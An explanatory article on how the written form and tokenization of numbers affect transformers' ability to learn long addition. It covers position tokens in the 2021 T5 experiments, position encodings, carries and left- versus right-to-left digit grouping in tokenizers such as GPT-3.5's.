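# How the Written Form of Numbers Affects Long Arithmetic in Transformers

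## How a transformer reads, aligns and adds numbers

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text units and predicts what comes next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use it. A transformer receives numbers as text and has to learn from text whatever it can do with them. For example, it receives the characters of 832, or some grouping of them, with no separate signal that the 8 means eight hundred or that 832 comes just after 831.

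How a number is written therefore matters a good deal. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) found that a model that failed at five-digit addition in ordinary notation learned to add numbers of up to 60 digits when each digit was followed by a marker of its decimal place. This result raises the question of whether the written form changes what a transformer can learn or only how many examples it needs. It also raises the question of whether a model that adds correctly has learned the rule of addition or a procedure that happens to work on sums like those in its training data. Addition is convenient for studying both questions because its rule is short and a program can generate and mark any number of examples.

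### Digits, vectors and attention

Before text reaches a model, a fixed procedure called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes one at a time. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a token as a word or part of a word. A tokenizer can split a number anywhere, so 368 might become one token, three tokens, or the two tokens "36" and "8". The examples here give each digit its own token, so "368 + 457 =" becomes eight tokens.

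The model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned during training. In the original transformer, each embedding had 512 entries. A token gets the same embedding wherever it appears, so the 8 in 368 and the 8 in 825 start out as the same vector, although one stands for eight and the other for eight hundred.

Anything that separates those two 8s has to come from the surrounding tokens, and attention is the only part of the network that moves information between tokens. In the account of Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, the model computes three vectors from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to i, and turns the scores into weights:

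$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here d_k is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. The result, a_i, is a weighted average of values. Suppose the model is computing the units digit of 368 + 457. It would be useful for attention to put about half the weight on the 8, half on the 7, and almost none elsewhere. The average then contains both digits, and the next stage, a small network that works on each position separately, can turn the pair into a 5. A transformer runs several of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel and stacks many layers of them.

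The formula compares the contents of a query and a key without regard to order, so without a position signal, a 5 in the tens place gets the same score as a 5 in the hundreds place. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) proved that if a single-layer transformer has no position signal, reordering the question's tokens without moving the last one leaves the first token of the answer unchanged. Such a model must begin its answers to "368 + 457 =" and "863 + 745 =" with the same digit, though the sums are 825 and 1608. They calculated that it could get at most 6.2% of three-digit additions and 0.13% of five-digit additions right. Deeper models that read from left to right can recover some order without a position signal, because each token can use only the earlier ones. Most designs still include a position encoding, which indicates where each token is in the sequence.

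An absolute encoding numbers the places in the sequence and gives each place its own vector, which the model adds to the token's embedding. In "368 + 457 =" the 8 enters as "8" plus "third place" and the 7 as "7" plus "seventh place". Vaswani and colleagues computed these vectors from sine and cosine waves. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) explains that the waves were chosen so that comparing two vectors gives a rough measure of the distance between their places. Other models learn the vectors during training. Jurafsky and Martin point out that late places turn up less often in training than early ones, so their learned vectors may be poor. If no training example reaches place 41, its vector keeps the random values it started with.

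A relative encoding makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens instead. The 8 of 368 and the 7 of 457 are four tokens apart wherever the sum appears in a longer text. Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) present rotary position embedding, or RoPE, as the common modern choice. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so position affects the attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. Other relative encodings learn one vector per distance, up to a cap. One of those in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) has a cap of 16, which would be awkward for long addition because the matching digits of two 20-digit numbers are 21 tokens apart, and the encoding treats 21 and 22 as the same distance.

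The model is autoregressive, meaning that it writes its answer one token at a time and each token becomes part of the input for every later step. After the last layer, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and in arithmetic experiments researchers usually take the most probable one. Given "368 + 457 =", a model that adds correctly writes 8. It then takes "368 + 457 = 8" as its input and writes 2, and after that 5. The model cannot go back to correct a digit it has written.

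### Three jobs in one sum

The school method sets the same sum out in columns:

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operand | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Second operand | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Sum of the two digits | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| Carry from the column to the right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit of the answer | 8 | 2 | 5 |

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure for addition as three steps. The first is to line up the operands so that digits of equal place value share a column. The second is to add the digits in each column. The third is to carry a 1 to the next column on the left whenever a column totals ten or more.

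Adding two digits is easy because there are only a hundred possible pairs, and a small network can store them all. Carrying is harder because it makes each column depend on the columns to its right. The 8 in 825 depends on the tens column, which in turn depends on the units. A carry can pass through many adjacent columns, forming a carry chain. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sorts addition problems by the length of their longest carry chain.

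Experimenters can train a model to add columns and to handle carries as separate tasks. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) includes a "no carry" task, in which the model adds the digits in each column and drops any carry, and a "carry only" task, in which it marks where the carries occur. For 368 + 457, the "no carry" answer is 715. The carries into the tens and hundreds add another 110, which gives the full sum of 825.

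Trained networks sometimes seem to divide the work in a similar way. Cho and colleagues examined one very small model, with one layer and two attention heads, that they had trained on sums of up to five digits and that wrote its answers units first. One head attended mainly to the two digits that make up a column sum. The other attended mainly to the three digits needed to tell whether a carry was due, which are the two operand digits one column to the right and the answer digit the model had just written there. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines mistakes in sums of three numbers. A small classifier could usually recover the correct column sum from the model's internal activations, which suggests that most wrong digits came from a wrong carry, though a minority looked like real failures to add. In the general-purpose models that Bie and colleagues tested, more than half of each model's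 errors were consistent with either a misaligned operand or a mistaken carry.

### Why lining up is hard

Aligning digits is easy on paper. A pupil writes 148 under 52 with the right-hand edges lined up, and digits with the same place value fall in the same column. A transformer receives both numbers in one line of tokens, so it has to work out which digits belong together.

In "52 plus 148", an example from Nogueira and colleagues, the 5 and the 4 are both tens, although the 5 is the first digit of its number and the 4 is the second. Both are tens because each has one digit to its right. To work out a digit's place value, the model therefore has to count the digits to its right, and that count can be longer in longer numbers. Nogueira and colleagues offer this as one explanation of why accuracy fell as numbers grew, even when every digit had its own token.

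A model that reads strictly from left to right has a further difficulty. When it processes the 5, the number could still turn out to be 52, 520 or 52,000, so its vector for that 5 cannot contain the place value. The model has to compute the place value at a later token. Models with a separate encoder avoid this problem because they take in the whole question at once, but they still have to count digits.

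Even with a relative position encoding, the model has to compute the distance between matching digits for each problem, because it equals the length of the second operand plus one. In "52 plus 148" the tens digits are four tokens apart, and so are the units digits. In "52 plus 1480" the distance is five. The position of a digit in the answer can also depend on a carry that the model has not yet computed. In "368 + 457 = 825" the hundreds digit of the answer comes four tokens after the hundreds digit of the second operand. If the first operand is 668 instead, the answer is 1125, and its extra leading digit increases the distance to five.

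In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) regard the arithmetic on positions needed to look up matching digits, such as finding the middle of the question, as the hardest part of addition for a transformer. They see no problem with comparing two positions or stepping from one to the next. But no natural set of position vectors supports arithmetic on positions at every length, and vectors trained on inputs of 20 tokens may not work at 50. They attribute this to the usual way of setting up and training these models rather than to a fundamental limit.

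The same reasoning suggests why a marker beside each digit would help. If the 5 of 52 and the 4 of 148 both stand next to a token that means "tens", the model can find the two equal tokens instead of counting. Queries and keys already make this kind of comparison.

### Training and testing

Some researchers teach addition by fine-tuning a pretrained model. They take a network that has already learned to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text, and train it further on sums. Nogueira and colleagues did this with T5, a language model from Google. Others, including Zhou and colleagues and Cho and colleagues, train a network from scratch, starting with random values and using only examples of the task. Nogueira and colleagues found that pretrained versions of T5 needed about a tenth as many examples as untrained networks to reach 100% accuracy on additions of up to 60 digits.

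Pretraining also affects how to interpret a success. A pretrained model's training data may already include many sums, and experimenters can't tell exactly which. They know every sum given to a model they train from scratch, so it provides a cleaner, though less realistic, test of the effect of the written form.

The lengths of the test problems matter just as much. A model trained on numbers of up to 60 digits and tested on new numbers of up to 60 digits cannot have memorized the answers, because there are roughly 10^120 pairs of 60-digit numbers. But it could still have learned something tied to those lengths, such as a separate rule for each place in the sequence. Length generalization is a stricter test that uses numbers longer than any in training. Zhou and colleagues give the example of training on 10 digits and testing on 20, while Nogueira and colleagues trained on up to 50 digits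 and tested on 60. Addition works the same way at every length, so a model that had learned it should also add the longer numbers correctly.

Failure on the longer numbers is harder to interpret than success. A model might handle columns and carries correctly and still fail because the input uses a position vector that training never updated. Zhou and colleagues do not expect perfect results at unlimited lengths, because networks have limited numerical precision and their training is noisy.

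Most of these experiments score answers by exact match, which gives one point if every digit is right and zero otherwise. This measure is severe for long numbers. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n digits of an answer right with probability p^n. For p = 0.99 and n = 60, that is about 55%.

| Chance that each digit is right | 5-digit answer | 15-digit answer | 60-digit answer |
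|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | 21% | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 55% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98.5% | 94% |

Accuracy can fall steeply as numbers grow even if a model still uses the same method and has the same small error rate per digit, because longer numbers give it more chances to make an error. A score near zero is also ambiguous, since a model that always gets 59 of 60 digits right scores no better than one that outputs nonsense.

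In practice, errors are not spread evenly over the digits. Bie and colleagues fit the carrying errors of several models fairly well by letting n be the number of columns that sum to exactly 9 or 10, which are close to the threshold for carrying. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum meet this condition. Misalignment errors follow a different pattern, because a single slip can make almost every digit of the answer wrong.

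## The 2021 experiment with position tokens

In their 1985 report on backpropagation, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams called addition the one problem that reliably left their neural network stuck in a poor solution. Nogueira and colleagues quoted that remark in 2021 and argued that, for transformers, much of the difficulty comes from the way people write numbers. In their main experiment, they tested this by changing only the text of the sums, without redesigning the pretrained T5 model.

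### Seven ways to write 832

They mention six written forms in their text, but their list of examples has seven:

| Name in the paper | 832 in this form | Reason for trying it |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal | 832 | It is the default |
| Character | 8 3 2 | Every token holds one digit |
| Fixed-character | 0 8 3 2 | Each place value always falls at the same spot |
| Underscore | 8_3_2 | Underscores give a hint of place value |
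| Words | eight hundred thirty-two | T5 met number words in pretraining |
| 10-based | 8 100 3 10 2 | The place value stands next to the digit |
| 10e-based | 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | As above, in fewer characters |

T5's tokenizer cuts plain decimals into pieces of uneven length, and a space after each digit prevents that. Spaces don't keep digits of the same place value at the same position, though. In "What is 5 plus 3 2?" the units digits are the third and sixth items, while in "What is 3 2 plus 1 5?" they are the fourth and seventh. The fixed-character form removes this variation by padding every number with zeros to the same length. The underscore form adds little to what spaces provide. It was meant to let the model find a digit's place value by counting the underscores to its right, but a model can count spaced digits just as easily.

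Number words looked promising because T5 was pretrained on a lot of English text and had probably learned that "hundred" is more than "ten". The words also name each digit's place value next to the digit.

The last two forms do the same thing systematically. Nogueira and colleagues call the inserted powers of ten position tokens. In the 10-based form, the position token for the first digit of a 60-digit number is a 1 followed by 59 zeros, whereas "10e59" takes five characters, so they used the shorter form in their later experiments. "10e2" labels the hundreds place, although in standard scientific notation it means 10 × 10², or 1,000. This shouldn't matter much to the model, as long as each place always has the same label.

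In this form, the question 368 + 457 becomes "What is 3 10e2 6 10e1 8 10e0 plus 4 10e2 5 10e1 7 10e0?" and the model has to answer "8 10e2 2 10e1 5 10e0". Writing the labels helps the model keep its place. After "8 10e2" it must write a tens digit, and both tens digits in the question are followed by "10e1". The labels don't help with carrying. The model still has to work out that the first digit is 8, not 7, before it writes the digits to its right.

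### Results with 1,000 training sums

For the main comparison, Nogueira and colleagues fine-tuned the 220-million-parameter version of T5 (T5-220M) on 1,000 additions. The model made 100 passes (epochs) through them in batches of 128, or roughly 800 updates. They repeated this with five different training sets, used another 1,000 additions to choose the best checkpoint from each run, and averaged the scores.

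The experiment used separate models for each maximum length, from 2 to 30 digits, each tested at its own maximum. A score at 15 digits therefore comes from a model trained on numbers of up to 15 digits. The range stopped at 30 because some forms, such as number words, would have needed more than 512 tokens for longer numbers.

The training and test sums came from different distributions. For training sums with a maximum of D digits, they used what they call balanced sampling, which picks a length d uniformly at random from 2 to D and then picks both operands from the numbers with exactly d digits. For test sums they used what they call random sampling, which picks each operand uniformly at random from 0 to 10^D − 1. About 90% of the test operands therefore have the full D digits, and another 9% have one digit fewer.

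The test is harder than it first appears because the operand lengths are distributed differently in the training and test sums. With a maximum of 15 digits, the 1,000 training sums include only about 71 at each length, while about 81% of the test sums have two 15-digit operands. The two operands always have the same length in training, but they differ in length in about 18% of the test sums. The two-digit test is a little easier than it should be, since roughly 9% of its sums will also be in the training set by chance.

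| Form | Accuracy after 1,000 training sums |
|---|---|
| Decimal | Poor at 2 digits, zero from 5 digits |
| Character | Falls with length, zero at 15 digits |
| Underscore | Falls with length, zero at 15 digits |
| Fixed-character | About 20% at 15 digits |
| Words | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits, fails from 20 digits |
| 10-based | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |
| 10e-based | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |

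Separating the digits clearly improved on plain decimals, but it was not enough for long numbers, where the model still has to count digits. Zero-padding removes that need and did better than spaces or underscores beyond 12 digits. Nogueira and colleagues take this to mean the model can, to some extent, memorize where each place value falls. The sampling may also have helped, since all 1,000 training sums have the layout of a 15-digit sum with padding, compared with only about 71 with spaces alone.

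The underscore result suggests that position tokens help because the markers differ from place to place. Position tokens also make the input longer, which could help on its own by giving the transformer more positions to compute with. Underscores control for this because they also add a token between digits, but the same one each time. They did no better than spaces.

Number words also have differing markers, and they were much more accurate than spaced digits at 15 digits. Their ceiling of 60% may be due to irregular English number names. In "eight hundred thirty-two thousand eight hundred thirty-two", the word "hundred" appears twice with two different place values. "Fifteen" merges two digits into one word, and zeros usually disappear. Nogueira and colleagues explain the collapse at 20 digits differently, suggesting that T5's pretraining text probably contained almost no numbers of that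 size written out in words.

### Earlier evidence from number vectors

The failure of plain decimals fits an earlier finding. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a small network, known as a probe, to pick the largest of five numbers using only the vectors that existing language models assign to them. With numbers up to 9,999, the probe was right 76% of the time using vectors from ELMo, which reads text character by character, but only 52% of the time using vectors from BERT, which reads word pieces as T5 does. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers suspected that word pieces caused BERT's lower score, because two numbers that are close in value can split in very different ways.

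Access to the digits seems to matter more here than anything ELMo learned about numbers. Wallace and colleagues also tried a character-reading network with random, untrained weights, and the probe reached 84% with its vectors. They had the alignment problem too, because their software padded short numbers on the right, which put the first digit of 11 (a ten) in the same slot as the first digit of 110 (a hundred). Padding on the left instead greatly improved learning, and the fixed-character form also pads on the left.

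But picking the largest of five numbers takes only a fairly good sense of size. When the probe had to add two numbers of up to 9,999, its typical error was about 46 with ELMo's vectors and about 455 with BERT's. An error of 46 in a sum of several thousand is small for an estimate, but it scores zero by exact match. In the 2021 experiment, models had to give exact sums of much longer numbers. Nogueira and colleagues concluded that single characters are adequate for small and medium numbers, but that long ones need a precise signal for each digit's place.

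### Do the markers need to mean anything?

A position token such as "10e2" could help because it matches the label on another digit, because it is a power of ten, which T5 might have partly learned about from pretraining, or both. The 2021 comparison can't separate these effects because it included no format whose labels match but have no numerical meaning.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried such labels on the same T5-220M in *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*. They wrote 11 + 25 as "G 1 C 1 + G 2 C 5", with G for the tens and C for the units. The letters were in alphabetical order in one version and random order in another. They trained the model on 1,000 sums of one to five digits and found that such markers improved its addition. Matching labels alone apparently produce some of the gain. But they did not compare letters with powers of ten, and their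 training sums were short, so the meaning of "10e2" could still help on longer numbers.

They also tested T5 on copying numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 2 2 2 2 2, which requires no arithmetic. T5 had trained on copying random numbers of up to five digits, yet it copied only 78% of the five-digit repeats correctly. When the digits are all the same, the model can't use the preceding digits to tell which one to copy next, so it has to count or remember its position. With letter markers, ordered or random, accuracy on repeats of up to five digits rose to 100%. This is fairly direct evidence that markers help a transformer find the right digit.

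In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) fine-tuned a newer model than T5, Qwen3-0.6B, on sums of up to 20 digits and supplied the digit positions through its position encoding instead of the text. Accuracy on sums of those lengths rose from 76% to 92%. Barman and colleagues point out that such a signal gives the model the alignment of the digits but no procedure for carrying, and this is also true of position tokens.

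### The 60-digit result and the effect of more data

In the abstract of their 2021 paper, Nogueira and colleagues report accurate addition and subtraction of numbers of up to 60 digits and conclude that models can learn arithmetic "from very few examples". Both statements are correct, but they describe different runs. The few examples are the 1,000 training sums that were enough for near-perfect accuracy up to 15 digits with position tokens. For the 60-digit result, the researchers trained for 100,000 steps of 128 examples each, or 12.8 million examples counting repeats, versus 100,000 examples in the main comparison.

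They ran this longer training with position tokens on four sizes of T5, for subtraction as well as addition. When the model wrote its answers in the usual order, leading digit first, the scores were:

| Parameters in the model | Addition, up to 60 digits | Subtraction, up to 60 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 99.8% | 83.0% |
| 220 million | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| 770 million | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| 3 billion | 100.0% | 99.3% |

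Model size had almost no effect on addition. Writing the answer with the units digit first also had little effect, except on subtraction, where the smallest model did better (93.4%) and the 770-million-parameter model did worse (94.7%).

A separate experiment on additions of up to 30 digits varied the training set from 1,000 to 10 million sums. It covered every form except the zero-padded one. With 1,000 or 10,000 sums, the 10e-based form did best, followed by the 10-based form, words, underscores, spaced digits and plain decimals. With 10 million sums, every form was more than 99.9% accurate except plain decimals, which reached 97.9%.

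In their introduction, Nogueira and colleagues describe the right representation as the difference between "a nearly-impossible-to-learn task" and an easy one. In their appendix, they make a weaker claim that their results support, which is that the model can learn addition in any of the forms with enough training data. Plain decimals scored zero on five-digit sums after 1,000 examples and about 98% on 30-digit sums after 10 million. The written form mainly changes how much data the model needs. The experiment stopped at 10 million examples, so it is unknown whether plain decimals would eventually catch up completely.

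To limit computation, Nogueira and colleagues cut the number of passes as the training set grew, from 200 passes through 1,000 sums to a single pass through 10 million. The largest set therefore gave the model 10,000 times as many different sums but also 50 times as much training, so some of the improvement with larger sets may have come from the extra training rather than the variety. The model that had a 2.1% error with plain decimals also saw each sum only once.

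*Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (Hong, Ma and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar speedup from a different method. The experiment used models whose tokenizer gives a short number a single token, so the models had to learn which digits each number contains. It added a term to the training objective that pushed the vectors for numbers into a regular shape reflecting the decimal system. With this term, a 7-billion-parameter model that was still learning two-digit addition reached 90% accuracy about five times sooner and ended at 100%, against about 95% without it. As in 2021, the model without help came close to the same accuracy, but much more slowly.

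### What pretraining contributed

A model that learns 15-digit addition from 1,000 examples may have already seen many sums in pretraining. Nogueira and colleagues examined this possibility in two ways.

Pretrained networks needed about a tenth as many examples as untrained ones, and the reduction was similar at 220 million and 3 billion parameters. Accuracy was measured with 0.2 million to 8 million examples, and no model saw the same sum twice. The comparison does not show why pretraining helped, because earlier exposure to sums could produce the same reduction.

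The second test used other number bases. Ordinary text contains some binary arithmetic but presumably almost no sums in base 3 or base 19, so a model that relied on remembered sums should do badly in those two bases. The test again used T5-220M with 1,000 training sums, 100 epochs and position tokens. The numbers were equivalent in size to 15 decimal digits, and the model wrote its answers starting with the units digit.

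| Base | Pretrained T5-220M | Same network from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 0% |
| 19 | 97.6% | 0% |

Memorized sums can't explain the scores in bases 3 and 19, and Nogueira and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps in some other way, which they don't identify. A network trained on a lot of text may have already learned to look for a token that matches another, which is the skill needed to use position tokens, but this experiment doesn't test that.

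The slightly lower score in base 19 could come from its rarity in text, but a simpler possible explanation is that the model had to learn 361 pairs of digits, compared with 100 in base 10, from the same 1,000 sums. Base 2 has only four pairs, but a 15-digit decimal number takes about 50 digits in binary, so the model apparently handled about 50 columns after 1,000 examples. The amount of data the model needs evidently depends on more than the number of columns.

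The zeros in the last column show that the paper's most striking result depended on pretraining as well as on position tokens. A network that started from random values and trained on the same 1,000 sums, with the same tokens, scored zero on exact match. Nogueira and colleagues expected this, because 1,000 examples are very few for setting 220 million parameters.

### A test of position encodings

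If a transformer can't tell which place a digit occupies, one could change the position encoding instead of the text. Nogueira and colleagues tested this on a small scale. Pretraining a new model for each encoding would have cost too much, so they trained small transformers from scratch, with four encoder layers and four decoder layers. The sums had 2 to 9 digits. For most lengths, they generated 10,000 sums and kept a tenth for testing. They compared three written forms, spaced digits and the two kinds of position token.

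With the sine and cosine encoding of the original transformer, the models failed to learn addition effectively. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that adding the position vector to the token's embedding may muddle two different kinds of signal. They then designed an encoding that indicates a digit's place within its own number. It divides a vector of d entries into n equal blocks, one for each digit of an n-digit number. For the i-th digit, counting from the right, it puts ones in the entries from u to v and zeros everywhere else:

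$$u = \left\lfloor \frac{d}{n} \right\rfloor (n-i), \qquad v = \left\lfloor \frac{d}{n} \right\rfloor (n-i+1)$$

For 271, each digit's vector of 512 entries has three blocks of 170 entries. The vector for the 2 has ones in the first block, the vector for the 7 has ones in the second, and the vector for the 1 has ones in the third. The width of a block depends on the length of the number, so the units digit of 71 has a different vector from the units digit of 271. This is harmless when all the numbers have the same length, but it would work poorly for adding numbers of different lengths.

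The place signal couldn't be added to the answer digits during testing, because it depends on the number's length, which isn't known until the model finishes writing the answer. Nogueira and colleagues trained some models with the signal on the answer and others without it. The models trained without it generally did better, because their training matched the test. The accuracy of the models trained with it varied erratically from one length to the next.

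The 10e-based form gave the best accuracy with every encoding and training method tested. So the written markers helped even when the encoding already identified the place of every digit in the question. This may be because the markers are the only signal of place in the answer.

The failure of the sine and cosine encoding is only weak evidence against it. These networks had about 9,000 training sums each and went through them 55 times with a very low learning rate. The T5 networks that started untrained were given millions of sums and reached 100% on 60 digits. With more training, the ordinary encoding might have worked in the small test too.

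### Changing the mix of lengths

Position tokens give the model the same information for numbers of every length. If the model used them as a person would, by finding the two digits labelled "10e1", adding them and moving on, the lengths it was trained on should not matter much. Nogueira and colleagues checked this by training T5-220M on 100,000 sums of up to 60 digits, drawn by either balanced or random sampling, and testing each model on both kinds of sum.

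The model trained on balanced lengths scored 100% on both tests. The model trained on random sampling, where about 90% of the numbers have 60 digits, also scored 100% on test sums sampled the same way, but only 1.4% on balanced lengths. There are 59 lengths from 2 to 60, so a model that could add only 60-digit numbers would score about 1.7% on the balanced test. The model reliably added 60-digit numbers but failed on nearly all shorter ones, even though every digit carried its label.

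This is the experiment's strongest evidence that the model had learned something other than the general rule. The main comparison of written forms could not have exposed the problem, because its models were trained on every length up to the maximum and tested within the same range. Nogueira and colleagues also found that accuracy was erratic on numbers longer than any in training, so the dependence on length affects both shorter and longer numbers.

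## How numbers are cut into tokens

Nogueira and colleagues had to put a space after each digit because T5's tokenizer, like those of GPT-2 and GPT-3, splits plain numbers into pieces of uneven length. People rarely write numbers with spaces, so developers of later models have mostly changed the tokenizer instead.

### Byte pair encoding

The uneven pieces come from byte pair encoding (BPE), the method most language models use to build their vocabularies. As *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes, BPE starts with a vocabulary of single characters and counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a large sample of text. It adds the most common pair to the vocabulary as a new token, replaces every occurrence of the pair with that token, and counts again. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a preset size, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-3. To split new text,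 the tokenizer applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

Whether a number gets its own token therefore depends on how often people write it. If "71" is already a token, 710 gets one when "71" followed by "0" becomes the most common remaining pair before the vocabulary is full. If 711 is rarer, it stays in two pieces, "71" and "1". In GPT-3's vocabulary, nearly all multiples of ten up to 990 have their own token, but Singh and Strouse found no clear pattern in the rest. GPT-2's vocabulary has single tokens for only 819 of the numbers from 0 to 999, according to *Convergent Evolution* (2026). Buckley (2024) points out in *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* that some longer numbers also have single tokens, including 10000 and the years from 1930 to 2020.

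Longer numbers without their own token can split in different places, even when they are consecutive. GPT-2's tokenizer cuts 2249 into 2 and 249, 2250 into 22 and 50, and 2251 into 225 and 1. The first token therefore counts thousands in 2249, hundreds in 2250 and tens in 2251. To add four-digit numbers, a model that reads them this way has to learn how each kind of split combines with every other, instead of learning one procedure, and some splits are much rarer than others.

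### One digit or up to three

A fixed rule that splits numbers before BPE starts counting pairs prevents this, because BPE never merges across those splits. GPT-2 already had such a rule for text in general, and GPT-3.5's version limited number tokens to three digits, as *SuperBPE* (2025) recounts. Other developers limited them to one digit.

With one digit per token, a model needs only ten number tokens. With up to three digits per token, it needs 1,110, because 7, 07 and 007 are different tokens. The three-digit rule only sets a maximum token length, though. *TokSuite* (2025) gives the example of a tokenizer that first splits 12345 into 123 and 45, but has no token for 123 and so splits it again into 1 and 23.

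Three-digit schemes also differ in the end of the number from which they start:

| Scheme | 1234567890 becomes | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| One digit | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 0 | Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, Phi |
| Up to three digits, from the left | 123, 456, 789, 0 | Llama 3, OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer |
| Up to three digits, from the right | 1, 234, 567, 890 | Arcee Trinity |

The token counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) show one token per digit for all four families in the first row. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists the newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight GPT models among those that use tokens of one to three digits. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 cuts numbers from the left, and *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) shows that o200k_base, the tokenizer of GPT-4o, does the same.

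Arcee, an American developer, cuts numbers from the right in its Trinity models and cites Singh and Strouse as the reason. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the developers say that their first splitting rule could take minutes on a document with a very long string of digits, so they replaced it with one that first splits off the one or two leading digits and then cuts the rest into threes.

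Anthropic does not publish the tokenizer of its Claude models. In 2024, Buckley asked Claude 3 to copy "1000" and limited the length of its reply. It wrote "1" when limited to two tokens and "1000" when limited to three. A tokenizer that cuts from the left would have produced "100" first, so Claude 3 apparently cut from the right. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) used Anthropic's token counter on two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The count rose at the 1st digit and at every third digit after it up to the 40th, which fits groups of three. Desyatirikov takes the groups to start on the left, but the counts would be the same if they started on the right.

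### The same sum cut from both ends

Singh and Strouse use the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 to show why the direction could matter:

| | Left cut, 1st token | 2nd | 3rd | Right cut, 1st token | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8302080 | 830 | 208 | 0 | 8 | 302 | 080 |
| 3529456 | 352 | 945 | 6 | 3 | 529 | 456 |
| 11831536 | 118 | 315 | 36 | 11 | 831 | 536 |

When both numbers are cut into three-digit tokens starting from the right, each token of the answer is the sum of the two tokens above it: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. If one of these sums reached 1,000, it would carry a 1 to the token on its left. This is the addition method taught in school, except that each position has a thousand possible values instead of ten.

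With the left cut, the operands' first tokens add up to 1182, and a carry from the second column makes this 1183. The answer's first token can hold only 118, so the final 3 becomes the first digit of the second token. The second column leaves 153. Its first two digits fill the rest of the second token, and its last digit moves to the third. Every boundary shifts by one digit because the answer has one more digit than the operands. If the second operand were 1529456, the answer would be 9831536, and its tokens (983, 153 and 6) would line up with those of the operands.

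Cutting from the left also changes where each place value falls within its token. The units digit is alone in its token in a seven-digit number, second of two in an eight-digit number and third of three in a nine-digit number. As *IGC* points out, a model has to know the length of the whole number to find the units digit. Cutting from the right always puts the units digit at the end of the last token. The model still has to work out whether a token stands for thousands or millions, but it has about a third as many tokens to count as it would with single-digit tokens.

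### The comma test

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cut numbers into tokens from the left. Singh and Strouse could send the models only text, not tokens, so they used commas to change where the numbers were cut. No token combines digits with a comma, so "8,302,080" splits into 8, 302 and 080, with commas in between. The operands had seven to nine digits, which make three number tokens under either cut. Singh and Strouse tested ten random problems for each of the nine combinations of operand lengths, and put up to eight solved examples in the same format before each problem.

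With eight examples, the commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for that month's version of GPT-4. These figures are rough because the test had only 90 problems, but the difference for GPT-3.5 is 20 problems.

Singh and Strouse tested whether commas helped simply because the models had seen many numbers written that way. They replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs, as in "8#302#080". GPT-3.5 did about as well with these as with commas, although hardly anyone writes numbers with hash signs.

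As with position tokens, the gain could also have come from the extra computation that a longer input allows. To test this, Singh and Strouse put separators after every third digit from the left, which adds the same number of tokens to the question but leaves the digits grouped as before. This didn't improve GPT-3.5's accuracy and often lowered it. In some cases the model seemed to "correct" the odd-looking numbers by adding zeros at the end. They also put extra spaces around the plus and equals signs, which lengthened the prompt from 195 tokens to 240, close to the comma version's 247, but this didn't recover the accuracy either. These results are good evidence that the gain came from where the numbers were cut.

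### Where the left cut failed

On a larger set of 1,300 addition problems, when numbers were cut into tokens from the left, GPT-3.5 failed mostly where the answer was longer than both operands, as in the worked example. It got only 8.25% of those 400 problems right, but missed only 56 of the other 900, where the answer was as long as the longer operand. With commas, it missed only 25 of all 1,300.

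The operands don't need to line up with each other. In 600 of the 900 easier problems, they had different lengths, so cutting from the left put digits of different place value in matching tokens. GPT-3.5 made only 56 errors in all 900 problems, so it must have answered at least 90% of those 600 correctly. It failed when the tokens of the answer didn't line up with those of the longer operand.

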